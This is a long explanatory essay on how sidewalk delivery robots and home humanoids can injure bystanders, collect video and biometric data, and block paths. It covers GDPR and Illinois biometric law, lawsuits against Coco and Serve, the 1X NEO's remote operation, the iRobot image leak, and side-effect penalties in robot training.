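Other reported injuries are still allegations. An Arizona woman has sued Starship, claiming that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working at a university parking garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). A New Jersey man says that a robot hit him while he was cycling (Cortright, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, 2026).

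These cases show how sidewalk robots can hurt bystanders, but not how often. Calculating an injury rate requires a complete count of the injuries one fleet caused and the distance that fleet covered in the same period. Lawsuits and news stories are a poor substitute for that count, since a bruised ankle rarely leads to either. Serve's figure of a million miles a month covers only its own fleet, so it can't be used to calculate Starship's injury rate.

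For humanoid robots, hours spent near people are a better measure than distance travelled, because a robot can work near people for hours without moving far. Suppose a company's humanoids worked in homes for 10,000 hours without injuring anyone. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate would be 3 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, a household that used its robot for two hours a day would have an injury every four or five years on average. Hours in factories, where most humanoids work now, would be weak evidence of safety in homes, because toddlers are rarely present in factories.

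## What robots record in public, and what privacy law requires

A robot company has to record near misses to count them, so its evidence that its robots are safe includes video of strangers. Some of that video is used to train later control policies, and some of it ends up with other companies or the police.

### From the lens to the training set

When a delivery robot passes a man carrying shopping, its cameras capture his face, his clothes and whatever is sticking out of his bags. Its lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse that bounces off him from three metres away returns in 20 billionths of a second, and many pulses together give the outline of his body. The robot's software uses this data to estimate where he is and where he is heading.

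If a delivery robot gets stuck, a bystander may appear on the screen of someone monitoring it. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, people who monitor Chicago's delivery robots can step in when complications arise. They may be far from the street. The Australian supplement to Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia as likely destinations for personal information, sent to recipients whose work includes teleoperation.

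Engineers usually need to label stored video before they can train on it. A person or a program might draw a box around the man and mark him as a pedestrian, and anyone who checks the box sees him again. Imitation learning can skip this step, because the remote driver's steering serves as the label. Either way, the clip joins a training set, where it may stay long after the lunch delivery.

Other companies may pay for copies of what robots record. Serve Robotics' 2025 accounts include fees from customers for data its fleet collected, in a category that also covers deliveries and advertising and brought in $1.6 million that year. In May 2026, the company warned investors that its business of licensing video and lidar data was unproven, so the trade in street recordings may still be small. Particle.news' *Niantic Confirms Pokémon Go Data Is Powering Coco Robotics’ Food-Delivery Robots* describes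 a related arrangement in which Coco's robots navigate with a positioning system that Niantic Spatial built from more than 30 billion images captured by players, and the robots' own images will help refine it.

Police may also obtain a robot's recordings. Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA* reports that Serve gave Los Angeles police its recordings of an incident involving one of its robots. Internal emails showed that the company could hand over footage on its own initiative as well as under a subpoena. Serve now promises to provide recordings only in response to valid legal process.

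### What the robot needs and what the company keeps

The robot needs very little of this data to avoid the man. Two numbers for his position, two for his velocity and one for his width are enough for a simple controller. At four bytes per number and three updates a second, these take up 600 bytes over a ten-second encounter. Ten seconds of video from one camera at 4 megabits a second takes up 5 million bytes, over 8,000 times as much. The robot has to process the video to get the five numbers, but it could overwrite each image a moment later.

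A company has several reasons to keep more of what its robots record. Its engineers want to find out why a robot braked or failed to brake, and its lawyers want evidence in case somebody sues. The recordings can also help bystanders, since someone knocked over by a robot may need the video to prove it. But that person needs only a few minutes of video from one robot, whereas almost any clip from any robot can help train a better control policy, so the company gains from keeping as many clips as it can.

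On *Safety & Privacy*, a page for the general public, Serve Robotics promises to collect only what it needs to navigate safely. Its formal notice is hard to reconcile with that promise. The robots collect video, audio and pedestrian movement patterns, and the listed purposes include mapping, training AI models, sharing marketing and analytics data with authorised third parties, and modelling human movement "for various applications".

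A company can collect less audio without giving up a function. The robots in Australia record audio for safety, and only when particular events trigger the microphones. Detecting a siren does not require recording bystanders' conversations, and Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that its cars' external microphones listen for sirens and that it has safeguards to limit the collection of voices.

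### Collecting less in the first place

The strongest protection is to process the data on the robot and then discard them. Nagahisa and colleagues' robot, which stores no past data for training, comes close to this. If video never reaches the company's servers, someone who breaks into them can't steal it. But the company also can't replay a near miss or train its next policy on an old one. It could recover some of this ability by uploading only the five numbers for each person. From those, it could tell that the robot passed the man at 55 cm, but not that he was looking at his phone.

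A robot could also use lidar instead of cameras. Lidar measures distances and doesn't record skin colour or facial expressions, so most people would probably prefer it to video. The data still isn't anonymous, because people can be recognised by how they walk. *LidarGait* (2023) tested software that does this from lidar measurements alone. In a dataset of 1,050 people, the software identified the right person more than 80% of the time. The researchers had earlier recordings of those people to compare with. A delivery company usually wouldn't have such recordings unless its robots met the same commuters every morning.

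A robot that senses only depth also can't see colour. Lidar can't distinguish a red pedestrian signal from a green one, and the Starship robot in Tallinn showed what can happen when a robot misreads a signal. A company might switch the cameras off in office corridors or mid-block, and back on at crossings.

### Blurring faces and deleting video

If the company keeps video, it can blur the faces with little measured loss in performance. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022) trained image-recognition networks on photographs with blurred or covered faces, and their accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) tested detection tasks, including on street scenes. Networks did substantially worse after training on images with whole bodies hidden, but the loss was minimal when only the faces were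 replaced with realistic artificial ones.

Neither study trained a robot to move through a crowd, where seeing faces may help more. People usually behave differently once they have seen the robot, and the direction of their gaze is a good clue to whether they have. Replacing a real face with an artificial one that looks in the same direction would preserve that clue, but heavy blurring might not.

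The privacy gain is harder to measure. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, warns that people in images can sometimes be identified even after the best anonymisation. A neighbour may recognise the man's coat, for example. Blurring software also misses faces. Suppose it detects 99% of them and the man is visible for ten seconds at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that his face is left unblurred in at least one of the 100 frames. In practice, misses probably cluster where the light is poor, so fewer people would be exposed, but each in more frames. A company that reports its success rate per frame therefore doesn't tell people in the video how likely their faces are to be visible at some point.

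Deleting video after a short time protects people even if the blurring fails. Knightscope, which makes security robots, limits the storage of raw video on the robot to 30 days in its *Privacy Policy*. Serve gives no number of days in its notice and bases retention on legal requirements, the need to defend against claims, and its contracts with delivery partners.

How much a retention limit matters depends on the size of the fleet. Serve Robotics reported about 9,800 hours of robot availability a day in the second quarter of 2026, including its indoor robots. Suppose a fleet's robots run for a total of 10,000 hours a day and each films 20 people an hour. The fleet records 200,000 encounters a day, so it holds 6 million at any time if it deletes them after 30 days, or 200,000 if it deletes them after one day. If it also copies 1% of encounters into a permanent training set, that set grows by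 2,000 a day. After 100 days the training set is as large as the one-day store, and from then on the deletion rule doesn't cover most of the stored encounters.

Companies that routinely delete footage may still keep it after an incident. A Serve spokesperson told 404 Media in 2023 that the company routinely deleted camera footage unless there were compelling safety or security concerns (*Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*). Bystanders can't judge how wide that exception is without knowing how often the company uses it.

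### What deletion leaves in the model

Suppose the man asks the company to delete his clip after it has trained on it. The company can erase the file in a second, but the policy stays exactly as it was. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, and in the simplest method each step is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × *g*ₜ

θₜ stands for all the weights after step *t*, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. *g*ₜ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the network's error on the current batch of clips rises fastest. Subtracting it makes the error smaller. If the man's clip was in the batch at step 500, it changed the weights slightly, and every later step started from weights that his clip had already changed. The company can't simply add his contribution back at the end, because all the later gradients would have been a little different without it.

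Retraining from scratch without the clip removes its influence completely, but it means repeating all the training. The company can reduce that work by dividing the clips into, say, 20 groups, training a separate network on each and combining their outputs. It then has to retrain only the network that used the man's clip, which takes about a twentieth of the work. But each network learns from only a twentieth of the data and may drive worse. A company that already retrains from scratch every few months could leave the clip out of the next run. If a company instead starts each new policy from the old weights, as is common for fleets that learn from their logs, the clip's influence carries over.

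How much this should worry the man depends on what the model produces. A navigation policy outputs speeds and directions, so recovering his face from it would be very hard. Models that generate pictures are riskier. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered close copies of some training photographs from image generators, including pictures of individual people. If the company trains a model to generate realistic street scenes for its simulator, faces in the training video could reappear in those scenes.

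He may also object to having contributed at all, even if nobody can recognise him. US regulators have sometimes taken such complaints seriously. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. An order like this gives companies a strong reason to get permission before training, because they could lose the model as well as the files.

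### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who is identified or identifiable. A robot's video of a man coming out of a doorway is personal data if his face is recognisable, or if somebody could reasonably work out who he is from the time, the place and the door, even if the company doesn't know his name. The *BrainOS® Privacy Policy* of Brain Corp, which makes robot software, defines "Robot Data" as machine output that does not relate to an identifiable person, and exempts it from most of the policy's obligations. That is reasonable for battery readings, but under European law a log of one person's movements would be personal data if somebody could link it to her, whatever the company called it.

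The regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, which can be consent or, among other options, a company's legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must have a lawful interest and need to process the data to pursue it. The interests and rights of the people affected, especially children, must not outweigh that interest. Waymo relies on this basis in Europe when it uses recordings from its cars to map roads and to test and improve its vehicles. It acknowledges that the recordings may include faces and licence plates, and says it has documented how it weighed its interests against those of the public.

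Under this test, the delivery company can easily justify processing the man's position to avoid hitting him. Training is harder to justify. Better robots are a legitimate aim, but if video without faces trains the policy almost as well, keeping his face visible is hard to call necessary. Licensing the video to another company needs its own justification, since he could hardly expect a food delivery robot to be gathering material for a third party's product. A company that systematically monitors public places on a large scale must also assess the risks to people's rights before it starts.

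A bystander recorded by a robot has a right to be told about it. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport. It held that such a camera collects data directly from the people it films, so they must get information at the moment of recording. The operator can put the most important points on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. A robot's camera is in much the same position as an inspector's. Serve's robots in Australia, where European law doesn't apply, already carry visible notices and a code that links to the full text.

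Without such a notice, even an expert may be unable to find information about the robots in a public place. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere what happens to the data they collect* describes a visitor who knew what to look for and searched the website of South Korea's Incheon Airport for information about the robots there, but found none.

Finally, the man can object. When a company relies on legitimate interests, anyone can object for reasons to do with their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Suppose the man is hiding from a violent former partner and doesn't want a dated video of his street in a collection that other companies can buy. The company would have to explain why it needs his clip in particular, which would be hard when it has millions of others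 to train on.

The identification problem also makes these requests harder. The GDPR doesn't require a company to identify people just to answer their requests, although the man can help by saying when and where the robot passed him. Waymo has a form for people without an account. Serve may require "enhanced verification" for requests about robot recordings, so the man may have to give the company more information about himself before it acts on his request.

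Bystanders can also request different things in different countries, even from the same company. Serve lets people in Australia request access to recordings of themselves, but its notice for the United States excludes information collected in public spaces from the state privacy rights it describes. A company can't cancel a legal right by leaving it out of a notice, but a passer-by who reads that exclusion probably won't pursue a request.

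### Written permission in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is narrower than European law, which covers every recognisable video, but stricter about consent, which European law often does not require. BIPA covers only a few kinds of data, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, and requires consent for all of them. Its definition excludes ordinary photographs. A private company collecting biometric data must publish a policy for storing and destroying them, tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data at all. The law firm Troutman notes that the statute is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. People can sue without showing that the violation caused them any further harm.

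The law also protects people who aren't a company's customers. In 2020, the ACLU sued Clearview AI over the "surreptitious capture and storage" (ACLU, 2020) of biometric identifiers from millions of Illinois residents, most of whom had presumably never dealt with the company. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop offering its database of faces to most private businesses in the United States.

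Another case involved someone more like a passer-by. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software analysed the faces in them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that BIPA protects people who don't use a service, but it rejected Zellmer's claim because the numbers the software derived from his face could not identify him.

If the same reasoning applied to sidewalk robots, their legality would depend largely on what the software computes. A robot could measure the man's outline to avoid hitting him, provided it couldn't recognise him the next day, but the company would need his signature to store a template of his face. Because the company can't ask bystanders one by one, the requirement amounts to a ban on scanning their biometrics. That is probably the better outcome for them, since they benefit without having to read a notice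 or fill in a form.

### The suits against Coco and Serve

On 9 October 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions in Cook County against Coco and Serve, according to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face data*. Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025. Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, the latest on 4 October. Neither man had asked for a robot, according to TechRadar's *'Sidewalk surveillance'*.

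The complaints allege that cameras and lidar measured the customers' faces and hands in three dimensions as they unlocked the robots to get their food, and that nobody told them. They also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they pass on sidewalks. The complaint against Coco alleges that the company shares robot data with OpenAI for AI training, and the one against Serve alleges that it licenses video and lidar data to other companies for the same purpose.

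Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so has never shared any. Serve says it doesn't use its data to identify people, and that its systems are not designed to do so or to create biometric profiles.

Serve Robotics' filings support part of the complaint by confirming that the company sells fleet data and licenses video and lidar recordings. The November 2025 version of its privacy notice already listed AI training as a purpose, so the company did not add it in response to the suit. None of this shows that the data are biometric. A video of Schain's hand on a lid is a scan of hand geometry only if software measures the hand, and the plaintiffs will need evidence from inside the companies to prove that it did.

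The plaintiffs are asking for $1,000 for each negligent violation, $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, legal fees, and court orders requiring the companies to comply with the law. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person by the same method generally count as a single violation, so Schain might receive only one payment for his three deliveries. Even so, 2,700 people at $1,000 each would be owed more than Serve's 2025 revenue of $2.65 million. News reports describe no procedural steps after the filing of the complaints, so no court has yet tested the claims. The proposed classes focus on customers, so a win would not automatically pay anything to the man with the shopping, but it could change what the robots are allowed to measure when they pass him.

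### Privacy on a public street

A company could answer all these complaints by pointing out that the man was on a public sidewalk, where anybody could look at him and, in most places, photograph him. If he had a right not to appear in a stranger's video, tourists, journalists and drivers with dashboard cameras would often violate it. This is a serious argument, and banning street photography to protect people from robots would do more harm than good.

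The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people keep a claim to privacy even where others can see them. On her view, every setting has norms about which information may flow, from whom, to whom and on what terms, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. For example, a doctor may share details of a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

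On a sidewalk, people glance at one another and forget. The robot's steering software does roughly the same if it discards the images. A remote driver who sees the man for a few seconds departs from this norm a little, because he can't see her looking. A permanent, searchable recording that a company can sell is unlike anything he expected from the people he would meet when he went out for groceries. If a neighbour filmed him every lunchtime and sold the tapes, he would have good reason to complain, even though each frame showed only what anyone on the street could see.

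American law has moved some way in this direction for government surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's detailed location history from a phone company, even though much of it consists of movements in public. The decision doesn't restrict what a robot company records for itself, but its reasoning applies quite well to those recordings. One robot sees the man for ten seconds, but a fleet that passes him every day could work out when he leaves home and notice if he stops going out.

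The main difficulty with Nissenbaum's view is that norms change. Doorbell cameras have already made recording on residential streets more ordinary than it was in 2004, and if robots film everyone for another ten years, companies will be able to say that people expect it. Nissenbaum presumes existing norms are right but accepts a new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Video that keeps a robot from hitting people could meet that standard, since a sidewalk is for getting around safely. Training on clips without faces probably could too, if it makes robots better at sharing the space. It is much harder to see what people on the sidewalk gain when a company licenses data about their movements for unrelated products, and getting used to the practice would not benefit them.

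## Homes where the owner agrees and others do not

In a home, unlike on a sidewalk, someone usually has a contract with the robot's maker, because someone bought the robot. Suppose a woman orders a humanoid for the house she shares with her husband and their four-year-old son. A nanny looks after the boy on weekdays, a cleaner comes on Fridays, and friends visit for dinner. The robot will film all of them, but only the woman has accepted the maker's terms. If her husband starts giving it chores, he becomes a user rather than a bystander, but using the robot does not mean he has agreed to help train it.

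### What the owner can agree to

A contract generally binds only the people who make it, and American courts have applied this rule to devices that listen at home. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a group of children sue Amazon over recordings made by its Alexa speakers. Their parents had accepted terms requiring private arbitration of disputes, but the children had not, and the children's claims were based on state recording laws rather than on the contract.

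Parents have some authority to agree for their children. US federal law lets a parent approve an online service's collection of data from a child under 13, so the woman can probably agree for her son. She can't agree for the friend he brings home from nursery, and being married doesn't let her agree for her husband.

Recording sound is a particular problem. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, while federal law generally requires the consent of only one participant. If a robot records the nanny and the cleaner talking in the kitchen while the owner is at work, possibly neither of them has consented, and the recording might not meet even the federal requirement.

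Hosts often decide things for their guests, which is a good argument for letting an owner have a robot in her house but a weaker one for letting a company keep the robot's video. A friend who dislikes the owner's large dog can go home, but a clip of that friend can stay in a training set for years after she leaves.

The owner's agreement is an even weaker argument against the objections of someone who also lives in the home. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that police without a warrant can't search a home on one occupant's permission while another is present and refuses. The Court reasoned that an ordinary visitor wouldn't feel free to enter under those conditions either. The ruling doesn't bind robot companies, but its reasoning is relevant because an employee who looks around a home through a robot's cameras is somewhat like a visitor.

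### Carers and cleaners

The company could ask the woman to collect signatures from everyone who works in the house. The nanny's signature would be weak evidence that she agreed freely, because she might lose her job and a reference if she refused. A live-in carer might also lose her bedroom, and perhaps a visa tied to the work. For this reason, European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data. Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik (2020), who studied nannies and home cameras in *Bystanders' Privacy*, point out that home, work and care also overlap in these jobs. For example, a nanny may have nowhere to phone her own doctor except the kitchen where she feeds the boy.

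A cleaner who objects to being recorded can more easily drop a client if she has ten. The robot is supposed to take over some of her work, so by letting it record her she may be helping to train her replacement. But a recording can also protect her, for example if a ring goes missing and the family blames her. An employer who wants an honest answer about whether she consents has to make sure she loses nothing by refusing. The simplest way is to leave the robot switched off during her hours unless she asks for it.

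### How NEO learns

The robot NEO is a good example because its maker, the Norwegian-American company 1X, is open about needing data from homes. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones and a memory that retains information about the people the robot serves.

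NEO can do simple things by itself, such as opening a door. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that anything taking more than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. For a chore it doesn't know, such as folding laundry, the owner books a session in "Expert Mode". A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset then does the chore by controlling the robot, and can see and hear what is around it. The session also gives the company an example to train on.

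An Expert session records data for later training and does not involve exploration. Improvements reach every NEO through software updates, as in other fleets. 1X has also announced a "world model", software that predicts how a scene will develop, which lets NEO generate its own actions in unfamiliar situations. That is closer to trial and error on the spot, and if 1X trains on the results, the people in the kitchen are part of the experiment.

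In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) suggest that owners schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. An owner who does this will often be out while the robot works, so its camera is more likely to record the nanny and the boy than the person who accepted the terms.

### Who can switch what off

Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, told The Wall Street Journal, "If you buy this product, it is because you're OK with that social contract." Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports the remark along with the protections 1X promised. No operator can take control without the owner's approval. The owner can mark rooms as no-go zones, and the company can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them. Rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active. BGR adds that it is possible to opt out of some data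 collection and sharing.

*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still listed essentially the same safeguards in late October 2026. They are useful, particularly the rule that no operator can connect unannounced. But even if the operator's view is blurred, the company's stored copy may not be. The no-go zones also conflict with what people want from the robot. Fortune (2026) gives cleaning the bathroom as an example of a chore that needs a remote employee, and the bathroom is the first room many families would make a no-go zone.

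The published documents contain much less about the robot than these promises do. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms*, dated 28 October 2025, define "you" as the individual placing the order, who consents to the privacy policy. They don't mention anyone else in the home. The privacy policy, dated 27 October, covers names, payments and website cookies but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or microphones. It also includes the usual assurance that the company doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children, which would be hard to honour in a home with young children. Buyers receive separate terms of sale at purchase, which may go further, but guests won't see them.

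A guest has few options, because only the owner controls the approvals, the zones and the schedule. 1X advertises that NEO can open the door to guests from its first day, so the robot may film a guest before her host has had a chance to mention it. If she knows what the ear rings mean, she can tell when a 1X employee is watching. She can ask her host to send the robot away, or she can leave. She can also write to 1X, whose policy offers deletion and other rights depending on where a person lives, but the company may first ask her to confirm her identity.

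The owner can also operate NEO herself from anywhere in the world, with the app and a headset. A nanny, or a husband in a failing marriage, may worry more about that than about a 1X operator in California. 1X has described the coloured rings as a sign that its own expert is active, but that description doesn't make clear whether they also show when the owner is operating the robot.

### The pictures from test vacuums

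In December 2022, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported a leak of images that a much simpler robot had taken inside people's homes. Test versions of a Roomba vacuum had taken them in 2020, and the manufacturer, iRobot, had sent them to Scale AI, which pays people around the world to label data. Guo obtained 15 screenshots that labellers in Venezuela had posted in closed online groups. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet. Another showed a boy of eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, with his face clearly visible.

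The labellers were breaking confidentiality rules by using the groups to discuss their work. But they had received the pictures as iRobot intended, and nobody had hacked the robots.

iRobot said the test robots went only to employees and paid collectors, who had signed agreements to send it video for training. A green sticker on each robot warned that it was recording. The company left signers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms. It declined to show Guo the agreements and said it was ending its relationship with the provider responsible for the leak. It is not publicly known whether the woman on the toilet had signed an agreement, and the boy was too young for his signature to mean much.

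Even people who signed did not always understand what they had agreed to. In January 2023, Guo reported that nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot's products had come forward, and most felt misled. Some had assumed that machines would process the images without any person looking at them.

One leak can't show how often this happens, and iRobot stressed that the vacuums it sold to the public had different hardware and software. NEO raises more concern on this point because the customers who supply its training data have bought the finished product.

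### Fifteen households design a robot

People who live together may well disagree about a robot that learns from data gathered in their home. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about such a robot. Of the 870 respondents, 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let the training happen. If couples were random pairs of these respondents, nearly half would have one partner who found the idea awful and one who did not. Real couples are more alike than random pairs, and people who answer such polls are not typical, but the disagreement is unlikely to be rare.

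Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked whole households what they would want. They invited 36 people, aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households to a laboratory that resembled a living room, where they met Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen, which a researcher openly controlled. Each household marked on its own floor plan where the robot could go, discussed hypothetical situations and proposed ways to protect everyone's privacy. In one situation, a woman calls out a reminder about a surprise party while the robot rolls past with its microphones on.

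Almost every household wanted to restrict where or when the robot could operate. But they recognized that a robot waiting outside a closed bedroom could still pick up what went on inside. One man said that arranging family life around the robot's routes would make him feel "held hostage" at home.

Most participants also liked user profiles. A login would protect each person's data, and the robot would give private reminders only to the person they were meant for. But the robot would have to recognise people by face, voice or fingerprint, so to keep things private from each other, family members would have to give it more biometric data. Storing the data only in the home would make sharing this data more acceptable, and many participants preferred local storage or a server the manufacturer couldn't access.

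Some participants didn't want the robot to record visitors without permission, and suggested unplugging it or asking visitors first. Li and colleagues recommend a "guest mode" that stops visitors from opening the family's data or giving the robot tasks without permission. This protects the household, but the robot can still record the guest. Profiles leave a similar gap, because only authorised users could see stored video in which they appear. A cleaner without a profile would appear in the video but couldn't open it.

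The study is good evidence of what families want before they own such a robot, but weaker evidence of what they would do once they had one. Nobody took Temi home, and participants admitted they might not use the protections they had just suggested. One man said constantly telling a robot to stop listening would be too disruptive. The participants were all partners, parents, children or siblings, so the study can't show what a nanny would ask for if her employer weren't in the room. It does show that asking everyone for consent is feasible, since every adult signed a consent form and the children agreed aloud.

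### Paid to film the kitchen

Micro1, the company in the CNN report that pays people to film their own chores, gets an average of about 40 hours of video a month from each person. They wear the cameras on their heads, so if a mother looks up when her daughter comes in, she films her daughter's face.

The mother has agreed and is being paid. Her family has no contract but may depend on the income, and a husband who objects to being filmed is asking her to give up paid work. She is also badly placed to protect his privacy, because she has to choose between stopping the camera and finishing the job. iRobot put its collectors in the same position when it left them to keep children out of the way.

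Micro1 could solve much of this itself. A robot learning to wash dishes needs video of hands, plates and water, and very rarely of a relative's face. Software could delete any footage that shows a second person before anyone labels it. If, for illustration, that were 5% of the total, Micro1 would lose only about 8,000 of its 160,000 hours a month. Paying for the deleted minutes too would remove the mother's reason to keep filming when someone walks in.

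### Europe's household exemption

1X plans to start selling NEO outside the United States in 2027. Owners in the European Union could rely on the GDPR's exemption for what a private person does with data in a "purely personal or household activity". If an owner uses the robot's camera to check that the oven is off and happens to see a friend in the kitchen, the owner doesn't have to give the friend a privacy notice.

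The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. In 2014 it ruled that a Czech man's use of a home security camera wasn't purely personal because the camera also covered the public footpath, even though he had installed it after repeated attacks on his home. An owner who sends a robot down the street for a parcel would probably lose the exemption too. An owner who uses a robot to supervise a nanny might also lose it, because the nanny is at work.

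The exemption covers only natural persons, so a manufacturer can't use it. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. If 1X only stored the woman's videos on her instructions, it would have limited duties. Once it trains its own models on them, it is deciding what the data are for, and it owes the full duties to everyone in the videos, including having a legal basis for using their data. The woman can't consent for her nanny by accepting 1X's terms.

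A guest might still try to hold the owner partly responsible. In 2019 the Court ruled that an online clothes shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and passing on visitors' data, because the shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. Booking an Expert session during a dinner party is somewhat similar, but the woman could reasonably answer that the shop was a business and she only wanted the dishes done.

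Someone who films her kitchen for Micro1 has a weaker claim to decide for the others in her home than a 1X customer does, because she is recording her family for pay. The difficulty of identifying bystanders doesn't excuse either company for failing to ask them, since each can ask its contractor or customer who else lives or works there.

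## Damage, blocked paths and who pays

Robots can also harm people by damaging their belongings or blocking their way. A delivery robot might knock over a parked bicycle, roll across a front garden, or stop on the only ramp between the road and the sidewalk. The law treats damage, trespass and obstruction differently, and someone whose path was blocked is the least likely to be compensated.

### Broken glass, front gardens and curb ramps

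Property damage is the easiest harm to recognise. In Chicago, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Serve sent people to clean up and said it knew of no injuries. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, mentions property damage and a cyclist's broken collarbone in Los Angeles.

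Entry onto private land rarely makes the news, probably because sidewalk robots mostly stay off it. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship robots in two English towns, where deliveries always ended at a public spot. In American law, someone who deliberately enters another person's land is usually liable even if no damage results, while someone who strays onto it through carelessness is liable only for harm. A policy that has learned to save ten seconds by cutting across a corner garden falls awkwardly between the two, at least until the householder complains and the company knows about it. (Drones raise separate questions about the air above the garden.)

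Obstruction can be the most serious of the three for disabled people. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was trapped on a Pittsburgh street with traffic approaching because a Starship robot was blocking the only accessible entrance to the sidewalk. The Spoon reports that another wheelchair user had described being blocked earlier that month, and that the University of Pittsburgh paused its robot programme. A stopped robot counts as safe under most of the safety measures described so far, but this one put Ackerman in danger because it had stopped.

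Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, tested a robot by stopping and turning around in front of it with her guide dog. The robot halted about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there, although she had hoped it would go around them.

The facts are less clear in the case of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and whose mobility scooter collided with a Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025. In ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says that the robot kept blocking his scooter, cut him off, stopped so that he hit it, and then backed into him. Serve told Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) that the robot came to a full stop after trying to give way. Both accounts could be partly true, since two people trying to let each other past in a corridor often block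 each other. But people can sort this out with a glance, and *Robots Among Us*, an observational study of delivery robots in San José, notes that eye contact and body language don't work with robots. After Chaney spoke out, strangers accused him of staging the collision and sent him death threats, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

These cases don't show how often robots block people. The official who manages Santa Monica's programme says in Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are infrequent, although Coco has 50 to 100 robots there. That is some evidence that serious trouble is rare, but most people who step aside for a robot don't complain to the city. Pelikan and colleagues even filmed someone pressing the button at a crossing for a robot.

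David Rodriguez, co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, told Tu that robots shouldn't use a sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user, but declined to specify a minimum width. US accessibility guidelines call for 1.22 m of clear width on a sidewalk, so a rough minimum for a robot 60 cm wide is 1.82 m free of trees and café tables. On anything narrower, the robot will obstruct the sidewalk even when standing still. Several robots together need far more room. On 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco's robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk after what the company called a deployment error (ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)).

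People who block robots can be arrested. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reports that this happened to a retired professor who was protesting against the robots in her neighbourhood.

### Training a robot to leave things as they were

Engineers can't list everything a robot should avoid disturbing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out a more general approach, which charges the robot for changing its surroundings:

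total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the state of the world after the robot acts, and *b* is the baseline state it is compared with. The term *d* measures how far *s* is from *b*, and β is the weight engineers give that difference. The weight should be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

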